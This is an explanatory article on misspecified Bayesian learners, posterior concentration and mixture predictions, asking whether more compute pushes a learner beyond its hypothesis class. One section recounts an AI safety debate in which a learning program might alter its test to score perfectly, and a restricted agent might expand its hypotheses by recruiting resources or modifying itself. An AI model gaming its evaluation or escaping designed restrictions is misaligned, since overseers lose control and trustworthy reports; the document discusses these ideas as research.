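# Does more compute push a misspecified learner beyond its hypothesis class?

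## What the question means and whose hypothesis class is at issue

In statistics, economics and machine learning, a learner is a person or program that uses observations to weigh possible explanations of its surroundings. Its hypothesis class is the set of explanations it can represent and give weight to. A learner is misspecified when that class leaves out the process that generates the observations. Almost every learner outside a textbook exercise is misspecified, because its surroundings are more complicated than anything it can represent.

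Researchers disagree about what more computing power (compute) does to a misspecified learner. On one view, compute only helps it find the best of the explanations it already had. On another, a powerful enough learner will move beyond a class that fits badly and start to predict or do things that none of its original explanations contained. The answer matters to AI safety because one proposal for controlling a capable system is to limit what it can hypothesise. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "hypothesis class" sometimes means the learner's class and sometimes the designers', and "compute" covers several different things.

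### Hypotheses, priors and the missing truth

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, begins with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to use colour and softness to predict which ones taste good. A hypothesis is a rule that predicts taste from those two features. The newcomer has to choose a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, before seeing any data. One possible class contains all the rules of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two values", each of which is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

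A Bayesian learner also assigns a weight to each of its hypotheses. The starting weights, which sum to one, are its prior. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. The new weights are its posterior.

Suppose the newcomer considers only two hypotheses and gives each a weight of one half. Under the softness hypothesis, 80% of soft papayas and 20% of hard ones taste good. Under the colour hypothesis, 80% of orange papayas and 20% of green ones taste good. The newcomer buys a soft green papaya and it tastes good. The softness hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and the colour hypothesis 0.2, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. A second soft green papaya that tastes good raises the softness hypothesis's weight to 0.94.

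Now suppose that taste depends on the orchard, that half the island's papayas come from the good orchard, and that colour and softness have nothing to do with it. The newcomer never considered orchards, so the orchard hypothesis has a prior weight of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the same exception in explaining how surprising evidence raises a hypothesis's weight "unless it is zero to begin with".

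The situation is realizable when the truth has some weight in the prior. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, notes that game theorists call this a "grain of truth". Mathematicians often assume realizability because it makes theorems easier to prove. *Understanding Machine Learning* drops the assumption after one chapter because, in its example, nobody can guarantee that a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness separates tasty papayas from the rest. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different.

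Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the formal definition used in economics. A learner's class of processes, Q(Θ), is correctly specified if it contains the true process, Q, and misspecified if it does not. They measure how far a hypothesis is from the true process by KL divergence, which is how much lower the hypothesis's log-likelihood is than the true process's, on average per observation. The closest hypothesis has the smallest divergence. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this measure to test AI systems. A class is misspecified if, for some action the system can take, even the closest hypothesis has a divergence above zero. The newcomer's class is misspecified by this test. Given only colour and softness, the true probability that a papaya is good is 50%, and both hypotheses have a divergence of about 0.22 per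 papaya (in natural logarithms) from that probability.

A learner can hold false beliefs even when its model is correctly specified. Esponda and Pouzo point out that it can be wrong about situations it never meets, because it gets no data from them. A newcomer who has the orchard hypothesis on the list but has only ever bought fruit from one orchard is in that position. A trip to another orchard would help this newcomer, but not one who lacks the orchard hypothesis.

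What a learner can represent depends on its inputs as well as its size. One of the textbook's examples of a finite class is the set of all predictors that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can implement. That set is vast, but if the programs receive only colour and softness as input, none of them can take the orchard into account.

### A strategy is a different kind of thing

A hypothesis is a claim about how the world works. A strategy (machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy) is a rule for choosing actions. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that plans uses its hypotheses to choose its strategy. Xu and colleagues define their agent's set of possible actions, A, separately from its class of world models. The agent weighs the models by how well they fit the data, then picks the action in A with the highest expected payoff under those weights. The class of models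 affects which action the agent picks, but not which actions are in A or what they really do.

A learner with bad hypotheses can therefore still have a good strategy. If the newcomer always shops at the stall by the harbour because it is close, and that stall happens to buy from the good orchard, the newcomer gets good fruit while knowing nothing about orchards. Someone who tried every stall and kept going back to the one with the best fruit would get the same result on purpose, also without a hypothesis about orchards.

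An agent may also choose an action that none of its hypotheses would recommend alone. Suppose the newcomer can buy a basket of soft papayas, a basket of orange ones, or a more expensive basket of papayas that are both. If only softness matters, the baskets are worth 10, 0 and 8 after subtracting the price. If only colour matters, they are worth 0, 10 and 8. A newcomer sure of either hypothesis would never buy the expensive basket, but one who gives the two hypotheses equal weight would buy it, because the expected values are 5, 5 and 8.

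A guarantee about a misspecified learner's predictions also may not extend to its actions. *Embedded Agency* discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts with a weighted mixture of every computable predictor and acts to maximise expected reward. There is a limit on how much worse AIXI's predictions can be than those of any computable predictor, and it holds whether or not the true environment is in the mixture. However, the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the mixture.

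The hypothesis class is harder to identify for many current AI systems because nobody wrote down a list of hypotheses for them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a training program strengthens whatever behaviour raised a score, and it need not consult any model of the environment. People who speak of such a system's hypothesis class usually mean the range of behaviour it could develop. A learner's "effective hypothesis class" is the set of hypotheses or behaviours it can reach in practice, given its model size, training, time to reason and surroundings.

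### The convergent rationality exchange

The word "effective" comes from a discussion that David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, started with *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). He asked whether systems that become more intelligent also tend to become more rational, in the sense of choosing actions for their consequences. His example was a program that learns to label data and is scored on accuracy. Because the data are noisy, the program can't reach 100% through better predictions alone, but it could if it altered the test so that every item had the same label. Krueger reported that in his experience ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the chance. Under a strong version of the convergent rationality thesis, they would start altering the test if given enough capacity and "optimization pressure".

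In the comments under the post, he applied the idea to hypothesis classes. He would call a reinforcement-learning agent with a heavily restricted hypothesis space goal-directed but probably not very rational. If the thesis is right, such an agent would tend, given enough compute and interaction, "to expand its (effective) hypothesis space to address inadequacies". He thought it might do this by recruiting resources in its environment, and eventually by modifying itself.

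Krueger was spelling out what the thesis implied, though people sometimes quote this as his own forecast. Of the strong thesis he wrote, "I suspect this picture is wrong." He guessed that imperfect agents sometimes improve their own reasoning but run into limits they cannot cross by improving themselves, just as repeatedly adding one never takes you from the finite numbers to the first infinite one. He thought random variation and selection might still push a system across such a limit. He also observed that rationality looks like a design choice, since engineers can build in a short planning horizon or a flawed model of the environment. Those restrictions are an easy way to keep an intelligent system in check if they hold, but they may fail unexpectedly if the thesis is right.

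Rohin Shah, summarising the post for his AI alignment newsletter, doubted that the thesis was a distinct claim, since "convergent rationality" sounded to him equivalent to convergent goal-directedness. He thought it was true only to the extent that people build a goal-directed agent in the first place, so it would not apply to Google Maps, for example. The one exception he allowed was that training on a hard task might produce a goal-directed process inside a system that nobody designed to have one. Krueger answered that an agent could pursue a goal very competently and still have a restricted hypothesis space. That seems right conceptually, but it does not answer Shah's practical point that something has to drive the expansion of the hypothesis space, and the obvious candidate is a goal that the restriction obstructs.

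Steven Byrnes raised a different objection. He pictured the possible goals and inclinations of an AI as a flat plain with dangerous patches. As he understood the thesis, the plain has a basin, with consequence-driven agents at the bottom and a steady pull towards them. Byrnes thought a system might drift into a dangerous patch, but he saw no systematic force drawing it there. In the thread he added several exceptions, including evolution among AIs that copy themselves and the tendency of random change to favour goals that many different programs could implement.

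But Byrnes's claim was about goals, and it doesn't apply well to hypotheses. Another commenter, dxu, had imagined an agent hard-coded to be certain that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). No evidence could change its mind, but if it built a successor, it would see no need to hard-code the same belief. Byrnes agreed that we should expect an agent with a goal about the real world to find and erase errors of this kind. He did not count this as an exception to his view, because the agent's goal stays the same. He and Krueger were therefore closer on restricted hypotheses than the image of a flat plain suggests. Dxu's example assumes an agent that is perfectly rational apart from one error, and dxu conceded that the argument might not apply to agents whose reasoning is less tidy.

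Abram Demski's comment was about the burden of proof. He did not hold the thesis himself, and called his position "not-obviously-not-CRT". But he thought that even a 1% chance that it was true would have most of the same practical consequences, so anyone whose safety plan depends on the thesis being false needs quite strong arguments against it. He recognised that this reasoning could apply too widely, since it would have made no sense to demand such a proof before testing an atomic bomb. There has to be some reason to raise the worry about AI in particular. One reason he gave is that natural examples of intelligence show a fair amount of strategic behaviour.

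Krueger mostly agreed, though he would rather reduce risk as fast as possible than wait for solutions that people can be highly confident in. Demski's argument about how to plan is sound, but it has no bearing on whether restricted learners actually expand their hypothesis spaces. Krueger conceded in the same thread that nobody had yet specified the thesis well enough for people to agree or disagree with it.

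### When the incomplete model belongs to the designers

An older version of the worry is mostly about our hypotheses rather than the learner's. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when we cannot imagine all of its possible strategies. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice cannot imagine every move it might play. But the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

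The usual reason for this is that the agent is smarter than we are. If you could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Yudkowsky adds a second reason that people often overlook. A program can surprise us because it searches a region of possibilities that humans find hard to handle, even if it is less competent overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this sort, so a surprise is weak evidence of superior ability.

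The problem disappears in a small enough domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basics, at least while the game stays on the grid. A companion entry, *Rich domain*, describes the domains where we should expect trouble as those whose search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and whose known rules do not let us easily exclude particular outcomes. Its scale runs from noughts and crosses as pure logic to the real world. Noughts and crosses on a physical machine sits in between, since a program might find a use for the hardware that has nothing to do with the game.

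Yudkowsky reserves the term "strong uncontainability" for an agent that uses facts we do not have. He gives the example of an 11th-century household that wants to keep cool. The household would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, without an explanation or a working model, because they do not know the physics behind it.

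The vocabulary of hypothesis classes distinguishes the ordinary form from the strong form more sharply than Yudkowsky's own does. The chess novice knows the complete rules, and so has the right model of the game, but lacks search. With unlimited patience, the novice could check why a move wins. The 11th-century household has the wrong hypothesis class, so it could study the sketch for years and still give it a low chance of working. Designers who miss a strategy for lack of search can hope to catch it by testing harder or running their own search, but if their model leaves out the relevant regularity, they may not see the danger even when shown the strategy.

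In *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, a short follow-up to his post, Krueger argued that convergent rationality has additional openings when the assumptions behind machine learning fail. Researchers routinely make assumptions they know to be false, for instance that every example is an independent draw from one unchanging source. In the laboratory they make this nearly true by working from a fixed dataset, but outside the laboratory it can fail.

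### Three readings of the question

The exchange and the air conditioner point to three separate questions that people ask in nearly the same words.

1. Leaving a fixed class. The hypotheses stay as they are. Can the learner still make predictions, or take actions, that match none of them?
2. Enlarging the class. Does compute add hypotheses or behaviours that the learner could not reach before?
3. Outrunning the designers. Does the system use regularities that its designers' model of the task left out?

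An imaginary example shows how independent they are. A fruit exporter's engineers build a machine to sort papayas and expect it to go by the fruit's colour and softness.

| What happens | Leaves a fixed class? | Compute enlarges the class? | Outruns the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers train it on ten times as many papayas, and it uses the single best rectangle | No | No | No |
| It averages the forecasts of several rectangles | Yes | No | No |
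| Engineers install a larger model that can also draw curved boundaries, as they planned, and it uses the best curve | No | Yes | No |
| It works from photographs, and the best rule in its existing class relies on the colour of the crate, which gives away the orchard | No | No | Yes |
| Only the larger model can represent the rule about crates, and it uses that rule | No | Yes | Yes |

The averaging machine is the most ordinary of these. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls learning "improper" when the output may come from outside the class, but doesn't consider this a flaw. In that setting, the learner succeeds if its error is close to that of the best rule in the class, even if its own rule comes from outside it. A designer who restricts the class therefore can't assume that the output will stay inside it.

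Different evidence bears on each question. The economic theory that Esponda and Pouzo review assumes a fixed hypothesis class. Its agents never consider that their model might be wrong, so its theorems describe how such agents behave but can't support or refute the claim that real learners acquire new hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo describe the study of how models get selected and change over time as a newer line of work. *Embedded Agency* argues that a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, whereas the standard Bayesian picture puts them all in the prior at the start. Stories of AI systems that exploit a loophole bear on the third question. As with the crates, the learner may have been able to represent the loophole from the start.

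### What counts as more compute

"More compute" has no meaning for an ideal Bayesian learner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the usual rules require logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical truth, so the ideal learner has already finished all its calculations. The encyclopedia uses Einstein to show how real reasoners differ. In 1915 he worked out that general relativity implied a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in the theory without collecting new data. The standard updating rule can't account for that change. It also can't add a new theory, since it only rescales the weights of possibilities already under consideration.

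Real learners have limited time and memory, and for them compute can mean at least four things:

- A larger model, with more adjustable numbers (parameters). The textbook points out that a class described by d parameters, each of them a 64-bit number, has at most 2^(64d) members, so doubling the parameters squares the ceiling. This is the plainest way to enlarge a class, though a larger model with the same inputs can still miss the orchard.
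- More data and more training steps for a model of the same size. The functions it could represent in principle stay the same, but training may now reach ones that it did not reach before.
- More reinforcement learning. Here the system tries things and keeps what scores well, so extra compute buys extra attempts. It widens the search over strategies, and the system's own actions determine much of the data it learns from.
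- More reasoning or search at the time of use, with the parameters left alone. A chess program that looks further ahead is one case, and a language model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers is another. Like Einstein with Mercury, such a system can draw consequences from what it already represents.

Developers often change several of these at once. A new model may be larger than the last one and have more training of both kinds and more time to reason, so comparing the two shows little about which change caused a new behaviour. It also matters whether the system's surroundings stayed the same, because a system that gains a notebook or a web browser can reach behaviours that no amount of computation alone would have given it.

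## Working out what a learner with the wrong hypotheses comes to believe

The easiest learner to analyse has a fixed hypothesis class, does not affect the data it sees, and receives independent observations from the same true process. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when all of such a learner's hypotheses may be false, its beliefs concentrate on the ones closest to the truth. Often a single hypothesis is closest, and with enough data the learner becomes almost certain of it.

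### What "closest" means

Each observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. Over many observations the average shift decides the outcome, which is why KL divergence, the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses to the truth, matters here. If q(Y) is the true probability of an observation Y, and q_θ(Y) is its probability under hypothesis θ, the divergence is

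KL(Q‖Q_θ) = E[log(q(Y) / q_θ(Y))],

where E is the average over observations from the true process. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the hypothesis gives the same probabilities as the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo warn that KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and a learner's only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.55 or 0.9. Although 0.9 is nearer to 0.75, its divergence is 0.092 nats, compared with 0.086 for 0.55, so the learner's belief settles on 0.55. The 0.9 hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 0.1, so each tail sharply lowers its log-likelihood. The first tail rules out any hypothesis that gives tails zero probability.

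In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) treats this as a practical weakness. Removing one outlier, or slightly changing the probabilities a model gives to extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions.

### Why the weight piles up

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives a theorem for a finite class of hypotheses. Its three main conditions are that every hypothesis has a finite divergence, that one has a smaller divergence than all the others, and that the prior gives each some weight. Under these conditions, the weight on the closest hypothesis tends to one.

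Esponda and Pouzo's version also covers continuous classes and says how fast this happens. Let C be any closed set of hypotheses that contains none of the closest ones. Let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest in the whole class. After t observations, the total weight on C is at most

L · e^(−t(ρ − o(1))),

where L is a constant and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The weight on C therefore decays exponentially in the number of observations. Their conditions are that the set of parameters is closed and bounded, that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters and never differ too wildly from the true ones, and that the prior density stays above some positive number everywhere.

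The proof has three ingredients. The first is the law of large numbers, by which the average log-likelihood a hypothesis loses per observation, relative to the truth, converges to its KL divergence. The conditions make this convergence uniform over the class. After t observations, the prior weight of a hypothesis with divergence D has therefore been multiplied by about e^(−Dt), relative to the truth. The second ingredient is the strict gap. If D* is the smallest divergence in the class, every hypothesis in C has a divergence of at least D* + ρ, so the total weight of C is at most about e^(−(D* + ρ)t).

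To turn this into a posterior weight, the learner divides by the total for the whole class. Prior weight near the best fit keeps that total from being too small. Suppose the prior gives weight w to hypotheses whose divergence is within half the gap of the best fit's, or below D* + ρ/2. They contribute at least about w · e^(−(D* + ρ/2)t), so the posterior weight on C is at most about e^(−ρt/2)/w. Narrowing this band can bring the rate as close to ρ as one likes, but makes the constant larger.

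The prior affects only that constant, unless it gives a hypothesis no weight. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decision theory, states that the search for the closest hypothesis covers only the prior's support, meaning the hypotheses to which the prior gives some weight.

### A fair coin and four wrong hypotheses

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who considers four chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For a fair coin, the divergence of a hypothesis θ simplifies to −½ log(4θ(1 − θ)), which gives the figures below. The last column assumes equal prior weights.

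| Chance of heads | Divergence (nats per flip) | Expected log-odds in favour of 0.6 after 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 123 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 490 |

The closest hypothesis is 0.6, and the next closest is 0.3. Each head adds log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, to the log-odds of 0.6 over 0.3, and each tail subtracts 0.56. The average gain is 0.067 per flip, or 67 over 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 20. Log-odds of 67 correspond to odds of about 10^29 to one.

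Luck matters much more early on. After 100 flips the expected log-odds are only 6.7, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and 0.3 has about a one in seven chance of being ahead. By 1,000 flips that chance has fallen to about one in 2,800. A prior that favors 0.3 only delays the result. A learner that started out thinking 0.3 a million times more likely than 0.6 would need about 200 extra flips to make up the difference.

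The learner is certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, but the coin is still fair. The learner would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the next flip is heads, and would lose 10 pence on average each time. The log-probability its hypothesis assigns to the flips also continues to fall behind the fair coin's by an average of 0.020 nats per flip, so after 1,000 flips a typical sequence is about 700 million times more probable under a fair coin than under that hypothesis.

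The odds can overwhelmingly favour a hypothesis that predicts the data badly, because they only compare hypotheses with each other. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an extreme case, in which one hypothesis fixes the chance of success at some value and its rival treats all lower values as equally likely. If all n trials are successes, the evidence favours the fixed value by n + 1 to one. If that value is one half, 99 successes in a row give odds of 100 to one in its favour, although the probability of that run under the hypothesis is only about one in 6 × 10^29.

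If we know that all the hypotheses are false, a weight of 99% on one of them can hardly be the probability that it is true. Jewson reviews a different reading, in which the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data, measured by log-likelihood, and staying close to the prior, measured by KL divergence. Bayes' rule gives exactly this compromise whether or not the class contains the truth. On this reading, the learner's 99% is a sensible summary of which hypothesis fits best, provided one accepts log-likelihood as the measure of fit.

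Simulated data from neuroscience show the same pattern in a less tidy setting. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares several models of how neurons in a patch of cortex connect. In one test, the researchers generated a wiring diagram from one model and removed that model from the candidates. The remaining weight concentrated on one or two of the other models, often ones similar to the missing one. Almost all the models that ended with no weight were among the furthest from the original. The hypotheses a misspecified learner rejects may therefore be more informative than the one it favours.

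### When two hypotheses fit equally well

If the learner has only two hypotheses about the fair coin, 0.25 and 0.75, then by symmetry both have a divergence of 0.144 nats. Berk used this kind of example to show that the learner's belief need not settle.

Each tail multiplies the odds of 0.25 over 0.75 by three, and each head divides them by three. The coin is fair, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. They reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values, and return to the middle infinitely often. The learner therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, whatever weights it started with.

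Although the evidence is balanced on average, in about 92% of runs a learner that starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses is more than 98% sure of one of them after 1,000 flips. This happens because heads and tails rarely match exactly. The two counts typically differ by about 30 by then, and a difference of four is already enough for odds of 81 to one. More data make this worse, because the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of flips.

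An exact tie is a special case, but a near-tie looks much the same for a long time. If 0.75 is changed to 0.74, which is slightly closer to the truth, the theorem guarantees that belief ends up on 0.74. But after 1,000 flips, the learner is still more than 98% sure of 0.25 in nearly a third of runs. The average advantage of 0.74 is only 0.013 nats per flip, so the accumulated advantage takes about 7,000 flips to exceed one standard deviation of the noise.

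Biologists appear to have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees from molecular sequences. They had long noticed that Bayesian methods gave implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* traces this to models that are nearly equally wrong, where the method gives one a high probability and rejects the rest. A misspecified learner's high confidence in a hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis is even the best one in its class, unless the data are plentiful relative to the difference in how wrong the hypotheses are.

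Some ties are also harmless. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, but only the first two ever occur, each half the time. One hypothesis gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.15. The two disagree only about outcomes that never occur, so every observation multiplies their weights by the same amount, and the learner's relative confidence in them stays the same as in its prior.

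In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which belief settles on a single point whether or not the model is correct. He found that this happens under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes the coin-flip and bell-curve models.

### Classes too rich for a list of parameters

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that, under two main conditions, belief still concentrates around the closest hypothesis even when the class is rich enough to be infinite-dimensional. The set of all smooth curves is one such class, because no fixed number of parameters can specify every curve in it.

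The prior must put enough weight on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the minimum. In a simple class almost any reasonable prior does this, but in an infinite-dimensional class a reasonable prior can easily fail to. Esponda and Pouzo recount that Diaconis and Freedman in 1986 found priors that put weight near the truth, in a weak sense of "near", but none on hypotheses within a small enough KL divergence of it. A learner with such a prior can't recover the truth.

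The class must also not be too complex. Any particular bad hypothesis is unlikely to fit a long run of data by luck, but an infinite class contains so many that some might. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore divide the hypotheses at each distance from the best fit into groups. A test can distinguish each group from the best fit, with a chance of error that shrinks exponentially as the data grow. The number of groups has to stay small enough for the total chance of error to shrink too. This condition also determines how fast the learner converges, which is generally slower for a more complex class.

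One of their examples is a learner that models its data as a blend of bell curves, with centres anywhere in a fixed interval. The true distribution need not be such a blend. If its density never exceeds some fixed multiple of the best blend's density, and the prior is suitable, the learner's beliefs converge on the best blend at a rate of log n/√n after n observations. This is only slightly slower than the usual 1/√n rate for models with a fixed number of parameters.

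A learner with a wrong hypothesis class can still get the right answer to the question someone cares about. For example, a learner might fit a curve to noisy measurements and assume that the noise is normally distributed when it isn't. All its hypotheses are false, but under suitable conditions it still finds the right curve, because the closest hypothesis is wrong only about the noise.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof and clarify which conditions the result depends on. They show that prior weight near the minimum divergence is not always enough for the posterior to concentrate around the best fit. In one of their examples, the data fall evenly between 0 and 1, while the best fit spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 2. The prior puts its weight on a sequence of hypotheses that increasingly match the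 best fit between 0 and 1 but place the rest of their probability between 1 and 1.5. The divergences of these hypotheses approach the minimum, but the hypotheses never come to resemble the best fit, because they differ from it between 1 and 2, where no data fall.

This counterexample gives little support to the idea that a learner will escape its class, since the learner's beliefs still become about as accurate on the data as the class allows. The counterexample also no longer applies if we measure distance in a way that ignores regions without data, as Ramamoorthi and his co-authors do for most of their results. On that measure, prior weight near a unique minimum is enough for convergence whenever the class is compact (roughly, when a finite number of hypotheses can approximate all of it to any chosen accuracy). It is also enough for a weaker form of convergence when the class is convex,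 meaning it contains every blend of its members. Other classes need further limits on their complexity or on how the prior spreads its weight.

### What more data and better calculation buy

A learner with a fixed class can use more compute to process more observations or to calculate the posterior more exactly. Exact calculation often takes too much compute, so real learners approximate. After 1,000 flips of the fair coin, a crude approximation might leave some weight on 0.3 that a better one would remove. Both uses of compute lead the learner towards near-certainty in 0.6, but neither reduces the remaining 0.020 nats per flip or takes its beliefs outside the class. A prediction averaged over several hypotheses may still match none of them.

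Jewson draws the same contrast between a bad prior and a bad hypothesis class. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot fix misspecification.

A misspecified learner may also misjudge how much it still has to learn. Suppose it estimates an average from measurements it assumes have a standard deviation of 1, when the real figure is 2. It will converge on the right average, but the range it considers 95% likely to contain that average will do so only about 67% of the time, even with a very large sample. Jewson describes a common remedy, raising the likelihood to a power below one so that each observation counts for less. A power of one quarter would fix this example. It would not help the learner with the coin, whose belief would still move toward 0.6, only four times more slowly.

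Other ways of learning have the same limit. Esponda and Pouzo note White's 1982 proof that maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that fits the data best, also converges on the one with the smallest KL divergence. Statisticians can replace the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers. This may change which hypothesis they select, but they still select from the same class.

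The result also does not require independent observations. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives sufficient conditions for convergence when every hypothesis is wrong and the data have complex dependencies. It also connects Bayesian updating with the replicator dynamics of evolutionary theory, in which fitter variants increase their share of a population. In these terms, Bayesian updating has selection but no mutation, so some other process has to supply the hypothesis that the coin is fair before the learner can consider it.

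## Checking whether its predictions can be better than any of its hypotheses

A learner can predict the correct probability of heads for a fair coin even if fairness is not among its hypotheses. Suppose its only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75. Predicting with either one loses 0.144 nats per flip relative to predicting with the true probability. If the learner weights them equally and averages their forecasts, it predicts heads with probability ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.5 and has no excess loss. This average is called a mixture prediction, and it is the most literal way for a learner with a fixed hypothesis class to leave that class.

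### Why Bayesian updating lets go of a good mixture

A Bayesian learner with equal prior weights makes this perfect forecast for the first flip but not for the second. If the first flip is heads, the next forecast is 0.625. The weights keep shifting between the two hypotheses, and in 1,000 flips they return to exactly even only about 24 times on average.

The learner moves away from the equal mixture because equal weights express the belief that the coin has one of two fixed biases, which makes a run of heads good evidence for 0.75. Someone who thought the coin was fair would attribute the same run to luck. Both beliefs give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, but the learner gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin.

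Averaging still helps the learner slightly. Over 1,000 flips it loses about 131 nats on average, while a learner that sticks to one hypothesis loses 144. The advantage per flip shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

A different updating rule can keep the good mixture. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes one that scores a set of weights by how well the resulting average predicts. If the class contains the truth, the weights concentrate on it as usual. If it doesn't, and some mixture predicts better than every member, the weights settle on the best mixture. A designer could also add every mixture to the class as a hypothesis. The coin learner would then consider every chance of heads from 0.25 to 0.75, including 0.5.

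### Convex classes and bad misspecification

A mixture of hypotheses cannot predict better than the closest hypothesis if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, because the mixture is then itself one of the hypotheses. The chances of heads from 0.25 to 0.75 form a convex class. The two endpoints alone do not, and neither do bell curves, since the average of two bell curves with well-separated centres has two peaks.

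Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call misspecification "bad" when some mixture is closer to the truth than every member of the class, and "benign" when none is. Which one applies depends on the truth as well as the class. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 puts all its weight on 0.75, so the misspecification is benign, although the learner still loses 0.07 nats per flip compared with predicting 90%.

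A Bayesian learner predicts at least nearly as well as its closest hypothesis, even when every hypothesis is false. For a finite class, the probability that the learner assigns to a whole sequence of data is the average of the probabilities under its hypotheses, weighted by the prior. If the closest hypothesis has prior weight w, this average is at least w times the probability under that hypothesis. The learner's total log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) can therefore exceed that hypothesis's by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. A more general version goes back to Barron in 1998.

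The learner's weight doesn't have to end up mostly on good hypotheses. Under bad misspecification, the average of individually poor hypotheses can predict better than the best of them. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression" because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

### A regression with half its data too easy

Their main experiment used linear regression, which models an output as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise. The learner considered 51 models, which used none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. All assumed the noise had the same variance for every observation.

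The noise variance actually differed between observations. The researchers tossed a fair coin for each one. If it landed heads, they set all the inputs and the output to zero, with no noise. If it landed tails, they drew the inputs at random and made the output 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. The closest hypothesis in the class has the right weights on the inputs and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the variances in the two cases. In a control experiment, they left out the all-zero observations and gave every observation a noise variance of 1/40, which made the class correctly specified.

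On average over 30 runs, the Bayesian learner did very well in the control experiment. When the data included the easy points, it favoured models with too many inputs and overestimated its accuracy. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that its squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 observations.

But the same learner did better than its best hypothesis on log-loss. In the run the researchers plotted, its cumulative log-loss stayed below that of the closest hypothesis until about the hundredth observation. Under the learner's own model and prior, the probability of a lead as large as the one it had after about 90 observations was less than e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

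The gain came from the easy points, where the inputs are zero. The closest hypothesis has to use the same variance everywhere, so it predicts too wide a spread of outputs at those points. The overcomplex hypotheses fit the data closely and have low noise variance. Their predictions are similar at zero and differ elsewhere, so their average is narrow at zero and wider elsewhere. In effect, the learner predicted noise that varies with the inputs, which none of its hypotheses could express.

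This came with a worse estimate of how the output depends on the inputs. Someone who wants a probability for each possible output should keep the mixture, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree that standard Bayesian updating is fine if only log-loss matters. The closest hypothesis would be better for making a single best guess.

Enlarging the class from models with up to 50 inputs to models with up to 100 made the problem worse. The learner needed many more observations to recover, while in the control experiment the extra models made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that with infinitely many models it would never recover, but they did not prove this. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) similarly says that with finitely many models the learner eventually selects the best submodel, but may choose very bad ones even at fairly large sample sizes.

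Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example "evilly". The effect is smaller if the easy points have a little noise of their own. But the effect doesn't seem to be limited to contrived examples, since they report that de Heide found the same overfitting in temperature records from Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London.

### Learning more slowly

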